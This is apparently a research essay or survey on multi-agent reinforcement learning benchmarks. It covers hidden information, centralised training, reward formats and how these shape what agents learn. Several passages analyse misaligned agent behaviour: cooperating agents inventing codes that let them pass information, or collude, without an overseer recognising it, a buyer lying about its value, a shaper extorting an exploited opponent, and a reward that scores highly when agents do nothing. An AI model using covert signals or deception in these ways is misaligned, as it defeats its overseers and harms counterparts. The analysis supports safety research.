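A training algorithm can use both the agents' observations and the global state. A running agent gets only its own observation, so it knows what another agent has seen or done only as far as the observation function allows. A researcher watching from outside can log the global state, but that log leaves out what each agent remembers and what a signal between two agents means to them. There is also no standard call for a monitor with a limited view. To study whether such a monitor can spot collusion, a researcher has to add it as an extra agent or write a filter for it.

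Environment libraries set defaults for what each agent observes. MAgent, a library for battles between very large numbers of agents, can give each agent a small map of the whole battlefield. PettingZoo includes MAgent's battle game but turns this map off by default, so agents need some implicit form of communication before complex group behaviour can appear. In PettingZoo's multiplayer Atari games, every player sees the whole screen. Both choices are reasonable, but they mean that a student studies coordination on local information in the battle game and a world with no hidden state in the Atari games, possibly without intending to.

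### Training with more information than the agents have

The global state exists mainly for centralised training with decentralised execution. The learning algorithm has access to every agent's history and the global state, but each trained policy can depend only on its own agent's history. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) divides these methods into two main classes.

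The first class, value factorisation, includes QMIX. Let Qᵢ(τᵢ, aᵢ) be agent i's estimate of how good action aᵢ is, given its history τᵢ. QMIX combines these into an estimate for the whole team,

Q_team = f(Q₁, …, Qₙ; s)

where s is the global state and f never falls when one of the Qᵢ rises. If every agent picks the action with its own highest Qᵢ, the team estimate is therefore also at its highest. After training, the researcher can throw f away, and the agents can act without s.

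The second class uses a centralised critic, a network that estimates how well the team is doing and is needed only in training. In MAPPO, a popular example, the critic receives the global state while the policies receive local observations. IPPO, a simpler related method, gives each agent a critic that receives only that agent's own observations.

Samvelyan and colleagues had in mind a single user who manages a distributed system and can specify its overall goal. For example, the owner of a fleet of delivery robots can pool all their data in a simulator. Competing firms would not normally let each other's agents train on their private histories, so a result that depends on centralised training may not carry over to agents with different owners. Those agents are the most likely to come into conflict.

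### Winning at StarCraft with only a clock

By 2022 the best algorithms were winning almost every battle on most SMAC maps. Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) asked in *SMACv2* whether the agents needed their observations to win. If a battle always starts the same way and involves no chance, a team can win by repeating a fixed list of orders, and hiding parts of the map makes no difference. SMAC was close to this case because its starting positions and armies never changed.

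The SMACv2 paper trained policies on StarCraft maps with MAPPO and QMIX, giving each policy only the time step and the agent's own number. The training algorithm still had the global state. On at least four maps, these MAPPO policies won as often as policies with normal observations. On others, such as 27 marines against 30, they did clearly worse but still won often. Both algorithms failed on only four maps, including five marines against six, and six melee fighters holding a corridor against 24 attackers.

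The clock-only policies also received SMAC's action mask, according to the experimental details in Ellis and colleagues' appendix. The mask lists the legal actions at every step, and attacking an enemy is legal only when that enemy is within a range of six. A policy that always prefers attacking to moving will therefore advance until an enemy comes into range and then fire, reacting to the battle without observing any enemies. Some of the clock-only policies' success may be due to the mask, but we can't tell how much without a run that removes it on the original maps.

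In a second test, which did not depend on how well blind policies play, Ellis and colleagues trained a new network to predict the team estimates of trained QMIX teams, either with the full observations and state or with every feature blanked out. If the features matter, blanking them should make the predictions much worse. On SMAC, blanking everything raised the error by at most 7% of the average estimate. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because an agent chooses by comparing actions, and the difference between a good action and a bad one can be small next to the average.

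### Random starts and hidden enemies

SMACv2 draws each side's units at random at the start of every battle. It also randomises where they stand, either mirroring the two armies across the map or surrounding the agents' team with the enemy. Units have their true sight and attack ranges from the game, apart from a minimum attack range, instead of one fixed value for all.

With these changes, the clock-only policy failed to learn a good strategy on any map, including those where QMIX and MAPPO won often. Ellis and colleagues trained each method for 10 million steps with three random seeds. Blanking the features now added at least 0.12 to the prediction error on every map they tested, compared with at most 0.07 before. MAPPO and IPPO performed almost identically, which suggests that the global state gave MAPPO's critic little help.

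Randomness makes agents use their observations of the battle, but they might still all see the same things. Ellis and colleagues call partial observability meaningful only if one agent observes something that matters to another agent's choices and that the other agent doesn't know and can't infer. SMAC had little of this because units started close together and could see further than they could shoot, so each could find its own targets.

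They therefore added a harder variant, the extended partial observability challenge. The first unit to spot an enemy still sees it as normal. For each teammate, the environment makes one random draw, and with probability 1 − p that teammate cannot see the enemy for the rest of the battle, even at close range. They recommend p = 0, where only the first spotter ever sees each enemy. With six units against five, teams came close to solving some maps at p = 1 but struggled to reach even modest win rates at p = 0, and p = 0.5 was hardly any easier than p = 0.

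To get this result, they had to remove the mask of legal actions. With it, p = 0 and p = 1 gave nearly the same results, because units could lean heavily towards attacking and rely on the mask to block any attack that was out of range. The mask was giving agents information that the designers had removed from the observation. Anyone who builds an experiment on hidden information has to check every output the agent receives, including lists of legal moves.

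### Overcooked with and without secrets

In Overcooked, two cooks share a small kitchen and a reward for every dish they deliver. Researchers use it to test whether agents can work with unfamiliar partners, including people. The usual test compares agents' scores with the partner they trained with (self-play) to their scores with agents from separate training runs (cross-play). A large drop in cross-play looks like miscoordination, as if each pair had developed habits that other agents don't share.

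In the original Overcooked, both cooks can see the whole kitchen. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) suspected that agents do worse with strangers simply because a stranger moves slightly differently and leads them into situations they never met in training. They collected states from games between separately trained agents and used them as starting points for further training. Each agent still trained only with its own partner, so agents from different runs could not agree on shared habits.

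On the Counter Circuit layout, agents with ordinary training scored 163 in self-play and 59 in cross-play, while agents trained with the extra starting points scored 184 and 140. On Forced Coordination, the gap between self-play and cross-play fell from 61 points to 8. Two of the five layouts had almost no gap to begin with. Most of the apparent miscoordination was therefore due to agents being unfamiliar with parts of the kitchen.

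OvercookedV2 limits each cook's view to a set radius and adds a recipe that changes between episodes. In one group of layouts, only one cook can see the recipe, and the other has to prepare the dish. The first cook can press a button that shows the recipe to both, but pressing it deducts points. Pairs that trained together usually avoided this penalty by inventing a code, such as putting a certain ingredient on the middle counter. On the simplest of these layouts, cooks scored 154 with their training partners. With strangers they scored −55, which is negative because wrong dishes lose points. Training on extra starting states raised the score with strangers only to −17 here, and the best of the four methods reached 46.

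The invented codes can also make oversight harder. Any observer with access to the global state can see the ingredient on the counter, but its meaning is encoded in the two agents' policies. An overseer with complete access to the environment could therefore watch agents pass information, or collude, without recognising it.

Newer AI systems have overcome most of this difficulty. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026), Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues gave language models a description of the rules and two hours to write a policy as ordinary code, which they could test only against itself. The finished policy ran without the model and had access only to its own cook's observations and a private memory. On the same simple layout, policies from separate runs of GPT-6 Astra scored 137 with each other, compared with 138 in self-play. On a layout where the cooks have no button and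 must agree on a code as they play, policies from separate runs of Claude Fable 5.1 scored 172, compared with 6 for the best earlier method. Coding agents had the highest cross-play score on all six layouts.

The gap in information was the same as before, so hiding the recipe allows miscoordination but does not guarantee it. The models' prior knowledge may have helped, as Chirra and colleagues acknowledge, since two policies written by the same model are not fully independent. However, policies written by different companies' models also worked together better than the best earlier method, and GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six layouts when asked.

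### An audit of 37 scenarios

Both redesigns were meant to make hidden information matter. *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it does in these and other popular benchmarks. The 37 scenarios include both versions of Overcooked, as well as SMAX, a fast reimplementation of SMAC-style battles with maps in the old and new styles. They also include MPE, where simple particles move and signal; MaBrax, where several agents control parts of one robot body; and Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own.

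They trained agents with IPPO and MAPPO, with ten seeds for each scenario, and compared policies that have memory with policies that react only to the current observation. The comparison is

Δ = J(with memory) − J(without memory)

where J is the average score and the two runs share the same seed, scenario and algorithm. Memory counts as helpful if Δ is reliably above zero on a statistical test (p < 0.05) and the policy's actions depend on its history.

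The other measures use conditional mutual information. I(X; Y | Z) is the amount by which learning X reduces uncertainty about Y for someone who already knows Z. In the formulas, Oᵢ is agent i's current observation, Aᵢ its current action, and τᵢ its record of observations and actions up to the previous step. Hᵢ is its history as the policy stores it.

- **Use of the present:** I(Oᵢ; Aᵢ), how well an agent's current observation predicts its action.
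- **Use of history:** I(Hᵢ; Aᵢ | Oᵢ), how much its history adds to that prediction.
- **Private information flow:** I(τᵢ, Oᵢ; Aⱼ | τⱼ, Oⱼ), how much agent i's information helps predict agent j's action, beyond what j itself has seen.
- **Same-step coupling:** I(Aᵢ; Aⱼ | Oᵢ, Oⱼ), how closely two agents' simultaneous actions are linked once both observations are known.
- **Influence over time:** I(τᵢ; Aⱼ | τⱼ), averaged over the episode, how much i's past helps predict what j does next.

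Tessera and colleagues divide each measure by the uncertainty in the action, so that it runs from 0 to 1. Estimates from limited data can be above zero by chance, so they repeat the calculation after shuffling each agent's actions within an episode. They count a property as present only if the real data score higher than the average for the shuffled data. The table shows how many scenarios passed.

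| Benchmark | Scenarios | Memory helps | Private information flow | Same-step coupling | Influence over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPE | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| SMAX, old-style maps | 9 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| SMAX, new-style maps | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| MaBrax | 5 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Hanabi | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Overcooked V1 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Overcooked V2 | 11 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 11 |
| **Total** | **37** | **16** | **26** | **24** | **30** |

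All 37 sets of policies made some use of history, but using it improved the score in only 16. In the other 21, agents with no memory of earlier steps scored about as well, although researchers present these benchmarks as tests of acting under partial observability.

The Overcooked redesign seems to have worked as intended, since the share of layouts with private information flow rose from 20% to 82%. Memory still did not help in any of the eleven new layouts. This makes sense because an ingredient left on a counter as a signal stays visible, so a cook that can see it does not have to remember it.

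This measure found information flow in 67% of both the old-style and the new-style StarCraft maps, so by this measure the redesign did not make it more common. Tessera and colleagues conclude that some old maps already had meaningful hidden information and that the redesign may not have increased it. The comparison is rough because it includes only three new-style maps. Those maps have random teams and starting positions but not the variant that hides enemies from teammates, which was Ellis and colleagues' main remedy for too little hidden information.

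Memory helped on all nine old-style maps, even though a clock is enough to win many SMAC battles. This may be because memory lets a policy count steps and so build its own clock. If so, some of the benefit of memory in SMAX comes from keeping time rather than from working out what is hidden.

The private-information measure has a more basic problem, which is that the exact value of I(τᵢ, Oᵢ; Aⱼ | τⱼ, Oⱼ) is zero in every scenario when agents act on their own. Agent j chooses its action from its own history and current observation, plus independent randomness, so once that history and observation are known, nothing agent i has seen can improve a prediction of j's action. The positive results must come from approximation, since an estimate from limited data cannot hold j's whole history fixed. They may still track something useful, as the jump between the two versions of Overcooked suggests.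 But the 26 of 37 is a rough indicator, and a generous one, because a scenario passes if any agent passes under any of the training set-ups. The measure of influence over time avoids the zero value because it does not condition on j's current observation, through which i's past actions can reach j.

Tessera and colleagues stress that all the measures describe the trained policies, not the environments. Hanabi depends on cards that only your partner can see, yet it failed on both memory and private information because IPPO and MAPPO did not learn to use memory well in it. A better algorithm could change Hanabi's results in the table.

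They examine the effect of observations most closely in MPE. In one task, a speaker that cannot move sees the goal and guides a listener through a narrow channel. This task produced the strongest influence over time, above 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. In another, agents must spread out over several landmarks without messages, and the use of history and private information flow were both highest. In a third, each agent sees the other's goal and can signal it at every step through a wide channel, and agents used history the least. All three tasks used the same algorithm, but they differ in their goals as well as in what agents see. A cleaner test would change only the observation function within one task.

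### Deception and bargaining need an information gap

A liar needs to know something that matters to someone else, who doesn't know it and can't work it out. Ellis and colleagues' definition of meaningful partial observability describes much the same condition.

Suppose a seller has an item that costs it nothing, and a buyer values the item at either 10 or 4, with equal probability. The seller names one price, which the buyer accepts if it is no higher than the item's value to it. If the seller's observation includes the buyer's value, the seller charges exactly that value, and every encounter ends in a sale. If the value is hidden, the seller can charge 4 and always earn 4, or charge 10 and sell half the time, for an average of 5, so it charges 10. Half of all encounters then end without a sale, although any price between 0 and 4 would have left both better off.

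The hidden value also makes lying worthwhile. A buyer whose value is 10 saves 6 by convincing the seller that it is 4. If the seller can see the value, the same lie achieves nothing, even though the payoffs and the order of moves are identical. A researcher who gave both agents the global state, perhaps to make training easier, would see no failed deals and no deception, and might wrongly conclude that the agents are honest.

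The global state still helps the researcher, who can compare the buyer's true value recorded there with the buyer's claims to find which were false. If an environment has no `state` call, the researcher has to read that value from inside the code. Neither method shows whether a false claim was a strategy or an error, because that depends on the buyer's policy.

A cooperative benchmark can give agents private information without giving them a reason to deceive each other. In OvercookedV2, the cook who sees the recipe gains nothing from misleading a partner who shares its reward. The benchmark is therefore suited to studying communication failures between agents with the same goal, but studying deception would require changing the rewards.

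### Seeing how another agent learns

Some research questions depend on information that is not in the environment's state. One example is opponent shaping, the study of agents that influence how other agents learn. A shaping agent could teach others to cooperate or train them to accept exploitation, so safety researchers have reason to study both uses.

The best-known method is LOLA, which Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters of two agents' policies, meaning the numbers that training adjusts, and let V₁ and V₂ be their expected total rewards. An ordinary learner changes θ₁ to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂), as if the other agent were a fixed part of the environment. A LOLA agent assumes that the other is about to take a learning step of its own,

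Δθ₂ = η ∇V₂

where η is the other agent's learning rate and ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ₂, the direction in which a change in θ₂ raises the value fastest. It then changes θ₁ to increase its reward after that step:

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) ≈ V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + (Δθ₂)ᵀ ∇V₁

Since the other agent's expected return V₂ also depends on the LOLA agent's parameters θ₁, the LOLA agent can alter the other agent's learning update Δθ₂ by changing its own behaviour. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, this gives it a reason to make cooperation more rewarding for the other agent. Two ordinary learners ended up defecting, while two LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat, cooperating after the other cooperates and defecting after it defects.

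To calculate this update, a LOLA agent needs the other agent's parameters (θ₂), rewards and learning rate. `step` returns observations and rewards, but neither `observe` nor `state` gives access to θ₂. Commitments that depend on reading another agent's code also need access that the interface doesn't provide. A researcher who runs both agents in one program can still do the experiment by passing the parameters outside the interface, but the result then assumes access that agents with different owners would rarely have.

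Foerster and colleagues also tested a version that estimates the other agent's parameters from its observed behaviour. Cooperation still emerged in a simple grid game, but this version still has to assume how the other agent learns. *COLA* (2022) points out that the original LOLA treats its opponent as an ordinary learner, which is wrong whenever the opponent is another LOLA agent. A later method, Advantage Alignment, doesn't need the opponent's parameters. According to *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026), it works with more than two agents and under partial observability. But its formula includes the other agents' advantages, which are estimates of how much better than usual an action was for each of them, so the learner needs some way to estimate what the others gain.

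Other methods need only a longer record of the other agent's behaviour. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025), a small language model, the shaper, played five episodes of 20 rounds against another model that updated its parameters after each episode. The shaper received the last pair of moves and a running count of all outcomes across episodes, but never saw its opponent's parameters. It updated its own parameters only after all five episodes. In the prisoner's dilemma, two ordinary learners settled on mutual defection, while the shaper got its opponent to cooperate and then exploited it.

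Standard interfaces allow this set-up, but the usual loop makes it easy to miss. Calling `reset` starts a new episode, and many training programs clear an agent's memory at that point. But a shaper has to remember across resets, and the other agent has to learn between them. If the program clears both agents' memories or updates both agents at the same moment, the experiment doesn't test whether one can shape the other.

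More access can also lead to less cooperation. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents on a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against simple fixed strategies chosen at random. When agents had to work out what kind of opponent they faced from its moves alone, they learned to cooperate with each other. When the observation instead identified every opponent from the start, by its parameters if it was a fixed strategy and by a flag if it was another learner, the agents ended up defecting against each other.

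Weis and colleagues explain this as a series of steps, each of which they tested separately. An agent that doesn't know its opponent learns to adapt during a game, which makes it open to extortion, because an opponent can reward it for cooperating on unfair terms. When two agents that have learned to extort play each other, each pushes the other towards cooperation, and further training strengthens this. An agent that can read its opponent's identity has no need to adapt during the game, so the later steps don't follow.

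The result comes from small networks in a single game and may not hold for larger systems. But a programmer might try to speed up training by telling agents whom they are facing. A researcher who tested only agents with that information might have concluded that self-interested learners cannot learn to cooperate.

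## Reward assignment: whose payoff is recorded

In the prisoner's dilemma experiments above, researchers could recognise extortion because each agent had its own reward, and they could see one agent's total rise while the other's fell. If the environment had returned only the sum, an extorted agreement and a fair one with the same total would have looked identical. The reward format determines what agents learn from and, unless researchers log something else, what anyone can find out afterwards.

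### Four records of one round

Suppose that in a single round A takes 2 coins from B, B takes 2 coins from A, and in the struggle they break a bystander's window, which costs 1 coin to replace. An interface could record this in at least four ways:

| Format | Record of the round |
|---|---|
| One shared number | 0 |
| One number per agent | A: 0, B: 0 |
| A table of who caused whose reward | A's move: A +2, B −2. B's move: A −2, B +2 |
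| Rewards plus a separate safety cost | A: 0, B: 0, cost: 1 |

If A and B had left each other alone, the shared number and the two individual numbers would have been the same. Of the thefts and the broken window, the table shows only the thefts and the safety cost shows only the window.

SMAC returns one reward shared by all agents. RLlib and PettingZoo's parallel interface return a separate reward for each agent. OpenSpiel's `rewards` function also returns a value for each player, although in many of its games every value is zero until the game ends.

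### Recording who caused a reward

The reward function in the Agent Environment Cycle (AEC) model, Rᵢ(s, j, a, s′, r), has the information needed for the table because it includes both the recipient i and the acting agent j. When A takes B's coins, i is B, j is A and r is −2.

A partially observable stochastic game (POSG) has no place for j, because its reward function takes everyone's actions at once and returns a single number for agent i. If rᵢⱼ is the reward that i received because of j's move, that number is the sum

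rᵢ = rᵢ₁ + rᵢ₂ + … + rᵢₙ

With two agents, the table has four entries but only two sums, so many different tables give the same sums. Nobody can tell from A's sum of zero that it gained 2 coins and lost 2. Terry and colleagues expect an interface that returns the whole table to be hard to standardise.

PettingZoo's standard loop also adds rewards together, since `last` returns an agent's accumulated reward. But PettingZoo also has a `rewards` attribute, which holds each agent's reward from the most recent step alone. A researcher can use it to build the table:

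```
for each agent named by env.agent_iter():
    obs, reward, done = env.last()
    env.step(policy(obs, agent))
    for each recipient in env.rewards:
        table[agent][recipient] += env.rewards[recipient]
```

Which agent a reward is attributed to depends on how the programmer wrote the environment. In the formal model, the environment takes its own steps, but most PettingZoo environments merge each one with the preceding agent's step. Rewards due to chance are then attributed to that agent, unless the programmer adds an agent called `env`. In a game converted from a simultaneous interface, all the queued actions run when the last agent moves, so that agent appears to have caused all the resulting rewards.

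Even a correct table shows only whose move triggered a reward. In Cleanup, one agent cleans the river, an apple grows some time later, and another agent eats it. The table records the reward in the row of the agent that ate the apple and leaves the cleaner's row empty.

### Luck in the pursuit game

Terry and colleagues found a case where merged rewards seem to have made learning harder. In the pursuit environment, eight pursuers chase 30 evaders on a grid, and each pursuer sees a seven-by-seven box around itself. When pursuers surround an evader, each one that helped receives a reward of 5.

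In each round, the pursuers moved, then the evaders moved at random, and then the code checked for captures. Pursuers could therefore do everything right and earn nothing because the evader had moved. Their reward was a single number that combined the results of their own moves and the evaders' moves. When Terry and colleagues described the game as an AEC game, they had to assign each reward to a particular step, which made the random part visible. They removed that part from the reward by swapping two lines of code whose order had not seemed to matter.

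They then trained agents four times with the random part and four times without it. Agents trained without it earned 22.03% more reward on average with Ape-X DQN and 16.12% more with PPO.

Some of this gain may come from easier captures rather than better learning, since checking for captures before the evaders move means that an evader that would have slipped away now counts as caught. If Terry and colleagues scored each group of agents under the rule it had trained with, the same policy would have scored higher under the new rule. Scoring both groups under one rule would separate the two effects.

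They also argue that a sequential interface would have prevented the problem. The formal model requires a designer to separate the evaders' moves from the pursuers', but the software merges the environment's step with the last pursuer's by default. If the evaders were rival agents instead of random ones, this merging would hide whether a pursuer lost its reward through bad luck or because another agent took it.

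### A public goods game with the rewards added up

Four agents have 10 units each. Each agent i chooses how much to contribute to a common pot, cᵢ, and keeps the rest. The environment multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally, so each contributed unit returns 0.4 to every agent, including the giver. If C is the total contribution, agent i's payoff is

πᵢ = 10 − cᵢ + 0.4C

| Contributions | Payoffs | Total |
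|---|---|---|
| All four give 10 | 16 each | 64 |
| Three give 10, one gives nothing | 12, 12, 12 and 22 | 58 |
| Nobody gives anything | 10 each | 40 |

An agent that contributes one unit gets 0.4 back, so it loses 0.6 whatever the others do. The game is a social dilemma because each agent does best by contributing nothing, but when all four do so, each ends up with 10 instead of 16.

Now suppose the training software adds the four payoffs together and gives every agent the total:

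π₁ + π₂ + π₃ + π₄ = 40 + 0.6C

Each contributed unit now raises the giver's reward by 0.6, so the best policy is to give everything. The rules, actions and observations are the same, but agents no longer have any reason to free-ride. Averaging the payoffs instead of summing them doesn't change this, since each unit still adds 0.15.

EPyMARL sums the agents' rewards by default. Its first version, described in *The Extended PyMARL Codebase for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, required environments to return one reward per agent and then summed them, so the interface provided individual payoffs that the trainer discarded. According to *EPyMARL 2.0*, summing remains the default so that new results stay compatible with old ones. Users can instead choose the mean, which also removes the conflict from the public goods game, or keep the rewards separate. But three of the nine algorithms listed,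 COMA, VDN and QMIX, work only with a common reward.

The default also affects the logs. With a common reward, EPyMARL logs returns computed from that reward, so the free-rider's 22 would not appear. With separate rewards, it logs each agent's return as well as the total.

The PyMARLzoo+ extension makes all of PettingZoo's tasks, including chess, boxing and rock-paper-scissors, available to this family of tools. *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis et al., 2025) gives an example loop for the extension in which `step` returns a single reward. If the extension adds up the players' rewards, as EPyMARL does by default, then the win and the loss in a chess game cancel out and the reward is always zero. The paper's experiments avoid this problem because they use only cooperative tasks.

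A reward total can mislead users even when the agents learn from separate rewards. In the Ray forum thread *Any other metric other than "episode_reward_mean"*, amohazab was simulating an auction and wanted each bidder to maximise its own reward. RLlib's headline score combines all the agents' rewards, so amohazab concluded that the agents were trying to maximise the combined figure. Another user replied that the score was only a summary and that each agent learned from its own returns.

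In another thread, *Achieving individual rewards with agent grouping*, a user was implementing a method in which agents exchange messages before each action. The user chose RLlib's grouping function because it let the code process all the agents together. Grouping also summed their rewards, which the user marked as blocking the task. This is one anecdote, but it is direct evidence of a reward format getting in the way of a study of communication.

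### Why researchers choose one reward

When agents share a reward, the best joint policy is the one with the highest expected total. With individual rewards, what is best for one agent depends on what the others do, and a researcher may not be able to say which of two outcomes is better. For example, if all four agents in the public goods game contribute 7.5, each gets 14.5 and the total is 58. The total is also 58 when one agent free-rides and gets 22 while the other three get 12 each. Under a shared reward, these outcomes score the same, so the researcher doesn't have to decide how much fairness matters.

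It also makes scores easy to compare, since an algorithm that averages 60 beats one that averages 50. However, a ranking on one benchmark may not hold on another. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that many algorithms with leading results on SMAC and a football simulator did worse than standard methods on other cooperative tasks. QMIX, which researchers often test on SMAC, scored almost nothing on all three of their warehouse tasks.

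Sometimes the total reward is what matters. In the warehouse environment, a robot earns 1 for delivering a requested shelf. The owner presumably doesn't care which robot delivers it, and robots that learned only from their own deliveries might compete for shelves. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) notes that individual rewards are hard to design and often create unintended social dilemmas. According to *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas* (2026), agents that maximise their own rewards can also deplete a shared resource. A designer who wants a working team has good reason to avoid both problems by giving every agent the same reward.

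Shared rewards can also work well without estimates of each agent's contribution. Many researchers have built methods to make these estimates, assuming that a team reward gives each agent too little information about its own contribution. *Avalon-M1* (2026) cites results in which PPO agents trained on the team reward alone matched such methods on StarCraft tasks. It describes training a team of language-model agents with only a collective reward and letting them learn their own roles.

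### What a shared reward rules out

Agents that all receive the group's total reward have no conflicting interests, so they have no incentive to exploit one another. Some may still get more than others of something, such as apples or meals, but this inequality affects neither their rewards nor the score.

A shared reward also makes remedies for conflict impossible to test. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* describes one, inequity aversion, which subtracts a penalty from an agent's reward when it gets more or less than the others. Suppose each agent in the public goods game loses β for every unit by which its payoff exceeds the average of the others'. When the others contribute everything, withholding a unit gains an agent 0.6 but puts it 1 unit further ahead, so free-riding no longer benefits the agent once β is above 0.6. The learning code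 needs every agent's individual reward to calculate the penalty. With a shared reward, all the differences are zero and there is no free-riding to prevent.

Reward formats also affect how researchers classify tasks. *Multi-Agent Learning Environments*, a page from the group behind EPyMARL, defines a task as cooperative if all agents receive the same reward at each step, competitive if one agent's gain is another's loss, and "collaborative" if the agents' ultimate goals agree but their rewards differ. The public goods game does not fit any of these well, since a free-rider gains at the others' expense but everyone gains if everyone contributes. If EPyMARL gives every agent the sum of the rewards, the game becomes cooperative by this definition, though its rules have not changed. *BenchMARL* (2023), a benchmarking library, avoids some of this confusion by listing the type of reward separately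 from whether the environment is cooperative or competitive.

### Separating payoffs from rewards

Coopetition-Gym, the 2026 benchmark for agents that both cooperate and compete, lets researchers change the reward without changing the game. Its environments always calculate a payoff πᵢ for each agent. A separate layer then turns the payoffs into the rewards that agents learn from, in one of three ways:

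- **Private:** agent i receives only its own payoff, πᵢ.
- **Integrated:** agent i receives πᵢ plus a share Dᵢⱼ of every other agent's payoff πⱼ, where Dᵢⱼ is between 0 and 1. Some environments add a further term for trust, loyalty or reciprocity.
- **Cooperative:** every agent receives the average payoff.

The weights can differ between partners. In an environment modelled on Samsung and Sony's LCD joint venture, Sony puts a weight of 0.86 on Samsung's payoff and Samsung puts 0.64 on Sony's, because Sony depended more on Samsung's factories than Samsung did on Sony.

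Applied to the public goods game, the integrated reward shows how much concern for others it takes to remove the dilemma. Suppose every agent puts the same weight D on each of the other three. A contributed unit costs the giver 0.6 and brings each of the others 0.4, so the giver's reward changes by

−0.6 + 3 × 0.4 × D = −0.6 + 1.2D

An agent gets a higher payoff from free-riding when D is below ½ and from contributing when D is above ½. A researcher can therefore vary D and observe how the conflict weakens, whereas EPyMARL's default of summing rewards corresponds to D = 1.

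*Coopetition-Gym v1* reports results for 16 learning algorithms, each trained with private, integrated and cooperative rewards. Switching from private to integrated rewards changed which algorithms led in 11 of the 20 environments. In nine of those, the lead passed from algorithms that train each agent independently to ones that use centralised training. In an environment based on Apple's App Store, independent learners led by 8.1% with private rewards, while centralised methods led by 1.7% with integrated rewards and 3.5% with cooperative ones.

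The paper attributes this switch to agents receiving part of their partners' payoffs. Comparing private and integrated rewards does not isolate that cause, because the integrated reward in this environment also includes a reciprocity term. The explanation is more plausible because centralised methods also led under the cooperative reward, which has no such term. The 1.7% lead is too small to rely on. Across the five environments of this type, centralised methods led by 2.9% with integrated rewards, but the confidence interval included zero.

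Another of the paper's measures is harder to interpret. To find how much of an algorithm's return comes from the D terms, it uses

(R_integrated − R_private) / R_integrated

where each R is the return under that reward. The median was 59.7% in the collective-action environments, which include a public goods game. But suppose the four agents in the example above always contribute everything, whichever reward they receive. With D = ½, each has a private return of 16 and an integrated return of 16 + 3 × ½ × 16 = 40, so the measure comes to 60% although nobody's behaviour has changed. To find out whether the reward changed what agents did, a researcher would need to compare their contributions, or their private payoffs, after each kind of training.

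The choice of reward can also determine whether training works. In an environment based on the Apache web server project, three related algorithms failed numerically in all 39 runs with integrated rewards and all 39 with cooperative rewards, but 35 of 39 runs with private rewards succeeded. *Coopetition-Gym v1* leaves open whether the failures came from including partners' payoffs in the reward or from the rewards being larger or more variable.

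Coopetition-Gym keeps the payoffs separate whatever the reward, so it can also test for exploitation. In the test, one agent halves its contribution while the others maintain theirs, and the outcome counts as exploitative if that agent gains and the others lose. The test uses fixed actions, so its result is the same for every algorithm. It measures whether the environment allows exploitation, not whether a trained agent would exploit the others.

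### High reward without any meals

A designer can try to put several concerns into one number by giving each a weight. Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026), in *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers*, tested a reward of this kind on the same puzzle they had used for DPBench. Philosophers who share forks took turns for five rounds, and each had to pick up two forks and then choose to eat. The whole table received one score:

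r = 1.0 × (no deadlock) + 0.5 × (throughput) − 0.3 × (variance in meals) − 0.1 × (idle share)

The first term is 1 if the episode ends without deadlock and 0 otherwise. Throughput is the number of meals per philosopher per round. The variance term penalises uneven shares, and the idle share is the fraction of actions in which a philosopher chose only to think.

The table gives averages over 30 episodes with five philosophers, all played by the same model.

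| Model | Reward | Deadlock rate | Throughput | Variance in meals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.866 | 10% | 0.105 | 0.211 |
| Grok 4.2 | 0.848 | 10% | 0.076 | 0.203 |
| Mistral-Small 24B | 0.827 | 17% | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.676 | 30% | 0.088 | 0.173 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.454 | 53% | 0.057 | 0.101 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.128 | 87% | 0.020 | 0.032 |

Mistral ranked third even though none of its philosophers ate. It scored 0.833 for avoiding deadlock in 83% of episodes and lost 0.006 for idling. The fairness penalty was zero because every philosopher had eaten the same number of meals, none. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored a perfect 1.0 in all nine conditions of a smaller test, also with no meals. The software could not read any of its output as an action, so its philosophers never picked up a fork.

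The formula overlooks missing meals and can also penalise the first ones. With five philosophers and five rounds, one meal raises throughput by 1/25, which adds 0.02 to the reward. But if only one philosopher has eaten, the variance is 0.16, which subtracts 0.048. A second philosopher's meal lowers the reward slightly further, and the reward stays below its starting level until a fourth philosopher has eaten. For all four closed models in the table, the fairness penalty was larger than the bonus for their meals.

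The table's total reward rises by 0.1 if every philosopher eats once and falls by 1.0 if they deadlock. A policy that maximised this reward would therefore leave the forks alone unless attempting that round of meals added less than about ten percentage points to the risk of deadlock.

Hasan and BusiReddyGari also trained Qwen3-14B on this reward. Its throughput fell to 0.008 and its deadlock rate rose slightly, to 90%. But they did only one training run, and the change in reward was well within chance, so the result doesn't show that training on the formula made the model stop eating. They recommend reporting meals and deadlocks alongside the reward, which would have exposed Mistral's result immediately.

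### A separate number for harm

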